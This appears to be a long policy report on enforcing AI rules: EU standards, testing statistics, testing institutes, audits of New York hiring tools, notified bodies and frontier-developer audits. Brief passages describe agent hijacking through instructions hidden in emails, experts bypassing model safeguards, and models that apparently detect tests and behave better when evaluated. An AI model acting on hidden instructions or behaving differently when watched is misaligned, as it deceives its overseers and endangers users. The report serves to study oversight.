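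American courts have dealt with a similar problem in disputes over software patents. One company puts its source code on a computer with no internet connection in a locked room, where the other side's experts can read it and print a limited number of pages. A regulator could inspect a model in the same way at the developer's own site. Evaluators would bring their tests in and take only the results out. If the room's computers could release no more than one gigabyte a week, copying an 800-gigabyte model would take more than fifteen years.

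A secure room does less to protect ideas. The training methods that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors might fit on a page, and an evaluator could simply remember them. Confidentiality rules have to protect such ideas, with penalties for leaks and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival developer. The AI Act already requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Officials can still make mistakes or be hacked, so examining the most sensitive material at the company is safer than accumulating copies in Brussels.

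The reason Anthropic gave for its redactions justifies withholding evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that doesn't build models. The regulator could read the full version of an assessment like METR's, check whether each redaction protects a real secret, and publish its findings without revealing the secret. California already requires developers that redact their published safety documents to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. Independent researchers could then check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

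## Technical standards and tests: turning a legal duty into something measurable

An investigator with full access to a model still cannot tell whether it breaks the law until someone has decided how well it must perform. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not set a number for any of them. Robustness is, roughly, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs contain mistakes or differ from what its developers expected.

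### What "appropriate robustness" leaves open

If the hospital system that ranks emergency patients is robust, it should give the same priority to a man who says he has chest pain and another who says something heavy is sitting on his chest. To check this, an engineer needs a metric, such as the share of patients whose priority changes when someone rewords their symptoms. She also needs a test, perhaps 2,000 past cases that nurses have rewritten, and a pass mark, say 2% or less.

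Each choice can change the test result. Suppose the priority changes for 1.5% of patients overall, but for 8% of those who speak the local language poorly, who make up a tenth of all patients. The system passes if the 2% limit applies to the average and fails if it applies to every group. In court, the provider's expert would cite the first figure and the authority's expert the second, and the judge could not choose between them based on the word "appropriate".

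The Act requires providers to state their system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An authority can therefore catch a provider whose product performs worse than advertised. A provider that claims low accuracy is less likely to fail this check.

Engineers can't settle the pass mark alone, because setting it means deciding which errors patients should bear. A stricter pass mark would keep some unreliable systems out of hospitals, but it could also delay one that detects heart attacks tired nurses miss.

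### From legal requirement to harmonised standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. In February 2026 the European Commission described how this works for AI, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The route has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies.
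2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but do not draft or vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, where outsiders can comment and national members vote. A second, formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission compares the finished text with the Act and the request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
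5. Providers that follow the cited standard gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume they meet the requirements it covers.

Because of the presumption, when a provider follows the standard, an authority that suspects a violation must show that the provider's system breaks the law. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way. If a standard turns out to be too weak, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

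The Commission reviews standards against a checklist, which requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. In February 2025, officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with the standards' structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. The Commission rejected it for the Act's quality management duty because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense and has a different overall objective. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

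### One standard finished, the rest in draft

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

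The table combines this with a list of the committee's main projects in July 2026 from *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), published by Luxembourg's standards authorities. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality; bias | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 | Drafts |
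| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Drafts |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Draft |
| Robustness | None among the main projects | Unclear |

An earlier sheet from Portail Qualité listed a draft on accuracy and robustness, but in the July list the same number belonged to the draft on transparency. The July list is not complete, so work on robustness may continue under another title. Still, a provider of the hospital system would not currently find a harmonised pass mark.

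CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An authority can use such a standard to check whether a provider has a testing procedure and follows it. However, a provider could meet the standard and still sell a system that makes too many mistakes.

CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to speed up the remaining work. In October 2025 they allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry. Comments made during the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the two bodies also asked the committee to have small groups of already active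 experts finish the drafts. Both measures save time but disadvantage people who join late or cannot attend every week.

These delays helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed to start those rules a set period after the standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. That was sensible, because under the Commission's plan a company with experts on the committee could have gained from delays in drafting.

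The new dates are still tight. EN 18286 took about a year to get from its public enquiry to citation. At that pace, any draft that had not reached its enquiry by June 2026 will leave companies less than six months to apply the finished standard before December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the EU for only buying itself time. Her main objection is that the Act demands too much, but her point about delay also applies to the standards, because a later deadline does not help experts agree on a pass mark.

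The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards fail. In February it had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed wider reforms, which include clearer rules on common specifications and a cut in the average time for making a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Even on a four-year schedule, a standard requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2027. That may be acceptable for rules on keeping records, but a list of test questions for language models would be obsolete by then. A standard could instead set out how to choose and run tests, while an authority keeps a separate list of the tests and updates it every few months.

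### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology companies dominate the committee and so write, in private, rules that have legal force. The group later complained to the Ombudsman.

The Commission answered that drafting standards requires industry expertise, and that companies are their main users. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list does not give professional affiliations. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients. It is also hard to tell from a headcount who has time to write the text. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its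 work on standards in all fields, not just AI.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission reads these rulings as covering only cited standards, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. People can comment during the public enquiry but cannot find out which company's expert proposed a clause or what the committee rejected. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the names of experts' employers and clients would take little effort and would not slow the drafting.

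### The code of practice for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The code of practice serves as a substitute, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025 with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission treats it as a practical tool similar to a standard, but the European Parliament Research Service points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

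The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety chapter breaks this duty into steps. A provider identifies risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model. For each risk, it defines tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and tests which tier its model has reached. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also consider features such as a model's autonomy, which the European Commission links to specific measures in the code.

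Companies commented on the drafts and had separate workshops with the drafters, so they helped write the measure the AI Office now uses to judge them. It matters more, however, that the code lets each company set its own tiers. Two providers might both define a tier and test against it, but one might treat a model as too dangerous once it helps a biology student, and the other only once it helps an experienced virologist.

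This arrangement exists because, as Hadfield argues, governments know too little about frontier models to write detailed requirements themselves. But the AI Office receives every signatory's framework and can compare them. If one company shows that a stricter tier is workable, the Office can ask the others to explain why theirs is looser. Over a few years, that could replace the pass marks each company sets for itself with a common one.

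### What a test can prove

Suppose a rule said that a chatbot must give dangerous medical advice in fewer than 0.1% of conversations about symptoms. A tester runs n conversations and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of that happening would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Once this chance falls to 5%, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

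n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p,

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This is the "rule of three" from the self-harm example, and for a limit of 0.1%, or p = 0.001, it again gives about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, she needs about 4,740 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

A compliant product can easily fail this test. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

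An authority that wants to prove a breach must instead show that the chatbot fails more often than the limit allows. At exactly the permitted rate, 3,000 trials would produce three failures on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven failures are strong evidence of a breach. One to six failures prove neither compliance nor a breach, and the result then depends on which side has the burden of proof.

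The rules also need to cover repeated attempts. A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing with no failures. If its developer can keep testing with fresh questions and submit only the best result, the chatbot has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A regulator should require companies to register tests in advance or report all of them.

Testers can't practically measure very rare failures. To show that an AI agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, they would need three million trials without a disaster. At $10 a task, that would cost $30 million, and the company might replace the agent before the testing was finished.

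The formula also assumes that nobody is trying to cause the failure. A test result that reassures a regulator about ordinary users can still mean that a determined attacker is likely to succeed. If 0.1% of the prompts an attacker might write get past a model's safeguards, trying 3,000 different ones gives him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where AI tests fall short

The calculation treats every trial as independent, like separate tosses of a coin. AI tests rarely work that way, because testers often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 100 scenarios with 30 versions each, and the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.5. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

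3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194.

If there are no failures, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is fifteen times the 0.1% she wanted.

Somebody also has to recognise each failure, and companies often use another AI model to grade thousands of answers. If that grader misses one dangerous answer in five, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 0.125% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. This error is modest and easy to correct if people have checked a sample of the grades.

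The gap between test results and performance in real use is harder to measure. A triage system that works in a large city hospital may fail in a rural clinic where nurses write shorter notes. The same model can be harmless as an agent with access to a calendar but dangerous with access to a payment system. Test questions can also leak into training data, in which case a good score may reflect memorized answers.

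In January 2025 the US government's AI institute showed how much a test result can depend on the tester's effort. It studied hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack in an existing test succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks that experts designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The 11% figure mostly reflected the weakness of the old attacks, so a regulator who relied on it would have underestimated the risk of hijacking.

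An update can change a model's behaviour, so the results of 3,000 trials without a failure may not apply to the new version. Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

These problems weaken evidence of safety much more than evidence of danger. If a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and another tester can reproduce the result, the model has that ability, however artificial the test was. Whether the finding proves a breach still depends on the standard.

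### Public testing institutes

Governments have begun to develop their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, publishes Inspect, free software that lets different laboratories run the same evaluation and examine the records. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had tested. However, the time they needed to bypass safeguards against one kind of biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Hours of expert effort may be a better metric for safeguards than a failure rate, because they indicate how much work an attacker would have to do. A regulator could require a minimum number of hours and raise it over time.

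The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which took its present name in June 2025. That September it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Testing a Chinese company suited the government's trade policy, but the gap is hard to dismiss because every model received the same requests.

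The EU's AI Act provides for testing support structures that can examine AI systems and give authorities technical advice on request. The AI Office can also call on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which helped review the draft standards. A separate set of facilities, launched in 2023, lets companies test AI products for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities before selling them. These facilities help cooperative companies find faults early, but an authority investigating a hostile company needs different help.

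The British and American institutes can supply metrics and tests, but neither has the legal power to set a pass mark. They also depend largely on companies' goodwill for access to models before release. The AI Office can compel access but has less experience of testing.

### Software that checks and restores compliance

People cannot repeat all these checks every time a system changes. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose that software should run them continuously. They cite an estimate that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and they expect manual checks to fall behind as systems grow more complex.

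Their design has two parts, the Inspector and the Mechanic. Applied to a tool that ranks job applicants, it would work like this:

1. The Inspector receives information about the tool, including its purpose, training data, accuracy, logs and arrangements for human oversight.
2. It finds that one dataset contains too many errors, and reports which dataset and which provision of the Act are involved. A single score would not tell the Mechanic where to start.
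3. The Mechanic corrects the data, retrains the model and updates the documentation, while watching for side effects such as lower accuracy.
4. The Inspector checks the tool again. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, the system can pause the tool.

The input information must be complete, up to date and verifiable. Verification is difficult when a model or dataset comes from another company that will not show it to outsiders, which Marino and Lane call an open problem. A regulator or auditor could provide an outside check by running the Inspector while the provider ran the Mechanic, but if the Inspector had less access, its diagnosis would be vaguer.

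The Mechanic would also lack some of its tools. Marino and Lane conclude that no tool can yet exist for a legal requirement that depends on unsolved problems in computer science. They find such problems in transparency, human oversight and data quality, and in making models robust, explainable and secure. These areas cover a large part of what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

Marino and Lane have proposed this system but not built it. They know of no program that examines documents, models and data together; existing ones either read documents or test models and data. To measure progress, they suggest collecting complete snapshots of AI systems that experts have labelled as compliant or not. They concede that experts may disagree about the labels.

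Another weakness is that the loop stops when the Inspector approves, so a Mechanic that tries enough repairs may eventually find one that exploits a gap in the Inspector's checks, much as a developer can retest until it gets a lucky result. Each repair also creates a new version of the model, which the earlier tests did not cover. Under the AI Act, a substantial change can require a new conformity assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. Continuous checking is therefore more promising than continuous repair. Software could already check for missing logs, outdated documents or a sudden change in error rates, and alert a person who decides what to do.

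### Duties that need human judgment

Some duties cannot be checked with the reproducible tests the Commission demands. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a part of the code that requires providers to assign responsibility for risks, give the people responsible "appropriate resources", and promote a "healthy risk culture". An official can check whether a company has named a person to oversee risk. She can also count that person's staff and computing budget, though the right amount depends on the model. Culture is even harder to assess, because she could survey engineers about whether they feel free to object to a release, but a company that knew its score mattered could coach them.

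Discrimination raises a different problem because there are several ways to measure it, and they can conflict. A hiring tool may be unable both to select equal shares of men and women for interview and to give equally qualified applicants equal chances. New York City's law on hiring tools uses one ratio, which makes the calculation easy but does not settle whether a particular difference is unfair. That depends on the job, the reasons for the difference and whether a less harmful method was available.

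Human oversight is only partly measurable. The AI Act requires that the people supervising a high-risk system understand its limits and be able to override it. A hospital could include 100 wrong rankings in a training exercise and count how many the nurses correct. If they caught 60, the authority would know much more than it could learn from a written procedure. It would still have to decide whether 60 was enough on a crowded night shift, and whether the hospital needed a better screen, more training or another nurse. Publishing the reasons for such decisions would give other hospitals guidance long before a committee could agree on a number.

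## Auditors, notified bodies and licensed private regulators

Few authorities have enough engineers to test every system they regulate, so many laws hand part of the checking to private auditors. How trustworthy an audit is depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor is allowed to see, who receives the findings, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

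The best-documented trial of compulsory AI audits began in New York City in July 2023. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their websites and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

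An auditor must not have helped to build, use or distribute the tool. During the audit, she must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor can still choose and pay her, and neither has to send her report to the city.

The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer whose tool strongly favours one group may keep using it under this law once the figures are published. Lawmakers expected publicity to discourage the use of biased tools, because candidates could avoid them and employers would want to be seen using fair ones.

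### How the impact ratio works

Auditors must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 160 of the men and 102 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 0.85. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. This tool would pass, but if it had selected only 90 women, the ratio would be 0.75, below the threshold.

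Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, it has selected 8% of the men and 2% of the women. The impact ratio for interviews, the decision that matters to applicants, is then 0.25.

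Small groups cause the opposite problem. In one of the city's worked examples, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, but there are only twelve of them. The example compares every group with the highest scoring rate, which two groups share, and one of those two has only four members. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

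### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found, then wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

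The study could not show that any employer was breaking the law, so its results do not mean that about 95% of them were. An employer needs an audit only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city's rule narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score and 45% on an interviewer's opinion needs no audit, but it would need one if it reversed those weights. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit.

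An employer with no visible audit might also be one that does not use such a tool, sent its notices by email, or hid the report on an obscure page of its website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the missing document is a breach. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped doing so for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

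Some employers had an incentive to break the law knowingly. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the researchers calculated that the fine for not publishing it is at most $547,500 a year. Auditors told the same research group that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

A register could have prevented much of this confusion. If every employer that used a hiring tool had to file a short statement of how much weight it gave the tool, inspectors would at least have a list of claims to check. The EU requires a similar filing from providers that consider their systems exempt.

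### What the published audits contained

Only nine (2.3%) of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings are more compatible than they look, because the reports in the smaller study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

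Missing data makes both results hard to interpret. Many candidates do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some people the tool had assessed. In the example with 400 men and 300 women, suppose the tool also assessed 100 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 102 ÷ 400, or 25.5%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.64. If they were all women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.26.

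Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. That is still far too high for a published ratio above 0.8 to be reassuring.

Auditors also had great freedom in choosing data. They could pool records from several employers that used the same tool, so a company could publish an audit that contained almost no information about its own hiring. When there were too few real records, auditors could use test data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator rather than the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access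 to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked in or around these audits. Many had audited companies that were already their clients. Some early audits came from another department of the same employer, in the belief that this made them independent. One auditor described a client that had no records of its applicants' sex and assumed an even split. Another said it would be easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results", though he would not do so.

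Auditors also struggled to get data, because most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, which hold much of the data but have no duties under the law. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what he needed. The city could not easily regulate vendors based elsewhere, but a state or national law could require them to cooperate as a condition of selling their tools.

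### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

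All 32 companies had published audits, so the sample covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. The review could not measure how many other employers should have published audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is hard to reconcile with a helpline that lost most complaints.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. After the Comptroller's review, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office more often. But it refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to do so. The Comptroller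 disagreed and has the stronger argument, since the law's text does not limit enforcement to complaints, though it also gives inspectors no special power to demand a company's records.

Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection, so they would benefit if employers believed them.

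### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's product laws rely on notified bodies, independent organisations that a member state approves to assess certain products before sale. Most are private companies that already certify lifts, toys or medical devices. A manufacturer chooses one from the approved list and pays it.

The AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems for listed uses, including hiring, credit and education, assess their own systems without a notified body. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. A hiring tool that needs an outside audit in New York can therefore be sold in Paris without one. Lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because certifiers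 had too little experience of such systems.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that follow harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems that do not follow the standards in full, or for which none exist | A notified body |
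| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, when outside assessment applies | The market surveillance authority |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that assesses the product |

Most of the harmonised standards are still missing, so providers of biometric systems may have to use a notified body. If the standards are not ready when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, every company selling face recognition to private customers will need one.

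A notified body has much stronger powers than a New York auditor. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If nothing else settles whether the system complies, the body can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. It may not sell consultancy to the companies it assesses, and the state that approved it can suspend or withdraw the approval. A provider can still choose the body it expects to be most lenient, but it must declare that it has not applied to another at the same time, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others.

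These powers are useful only if the body uses them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the company's business records unless something suggested a problem. A reviewer who saw only the paperwork for the approved silicone was unlikely to discover the industrial silicone.

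The EU could also run short of notified bodies. When its stricter rules for medical devices began to apply in May 2021, member states had approved only about 20 bodies under them, fewer than half as many as under the old rules. Manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 lawmakers gave them until 2027 or 2028 to bring older devices under the new rules. Assessing AI systems takes rarer skills, and notified bodies have to compete with AI companies to hire people who can examine a model's parameters.

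### Assessors in American settlements

American regulators often require an outside assessor as part of a settlement. In 2012 the FTC settled a privacy case against Facebook on terms that required independent assessments every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, whose report on the period from February 2015 to February 2017 found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users without their consent. The number of users affected was later estimated at up to 87 million.

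The assessor could reach its conclusion partly because of how such orders worked. The lawyer Megan Gray, who studied them in 2018, found that assessors often relied on management's statements and tested a company against controls it had designed itself. Facebook paid for the reports and could cite them as proof of good conduct while it continued the practices that had led to the case.

The FTC changed the terms in a new settlement, which a court approved in 2020. The assessor must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what managers assert. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who also reports every quarter to a committee of Facebook's board. In 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. That is a clear improvement on an assessor who misses such problems, although one company's experience cannot prove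 that the new terms made the difference.

### What happens when the auditor stops depending on the client

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013 on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required pollution audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit.

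The researchers changed the system for a random group of factories by assigning the auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their figures were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

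The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. It is also easier to re-measure smoke from a chimney than the safety of an AI model. But the basic reforms would suit audits of hiring tools well. New York could charge each employer a fee, assign auditors by lottery and have a second auditor repeat one audit in ten. Auditors would then have no reason to please the employer, and the chance of a repeat audit would give them some reason to be accurate.

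### Auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

The paper recommends auditing the whole company as well as its models. An auditor would examine how well the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how it decides whether a release is safe. An audit limited to public products would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The audit's findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update or a serious incident.

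Because the word "audit" can describe anything from a week of testing to months inside a company, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. They tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and covers risks across the organisation.
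- Level 3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It is not feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. By this measure, even a good audit today cannot rule out that a company has deceived its auditor. METR's stay at Anthropic, which included interviews and internal data, had some features of the second level, but it addressed one question and depended on the company's invitation.

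The paper proposes letting companies keep paying private auditors for now, but calls for urgent work on alternatives. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it had audited. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would accredit audit firms and could expel bad ones.

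The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Its inspectors review a sample of financial audits each year. In the 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits they examined had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had signed off on the accounts without enough evidence. The inspectors choose riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Still, these were experienced firms applying detailed standards that have no equivalent in AI.

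Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would gain from compulsory audits, including evaluators, a product-testing company and an AI insurer. That is a reason to be cautious about its optimistic claims about how fast the industry could grow, but not about its argument that companies should not audit themselves.

European law already pushes the leading developers some way in this direction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models. They may skip this if the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Because a shortage of evaluators can excuse developers from outside evaluation, the code would achieve more if the EU helped to train and accredit evaluators.

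### The White House accord

American developers accepted outside auditors in principle on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

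The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they committed to minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Each auditor may start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. That could be useful if the auditors help to make the standards strict, but it would be worse if each company wrote standards that its new auditor could easily approve.

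The published commitments leave open most of what the older schemes settle.

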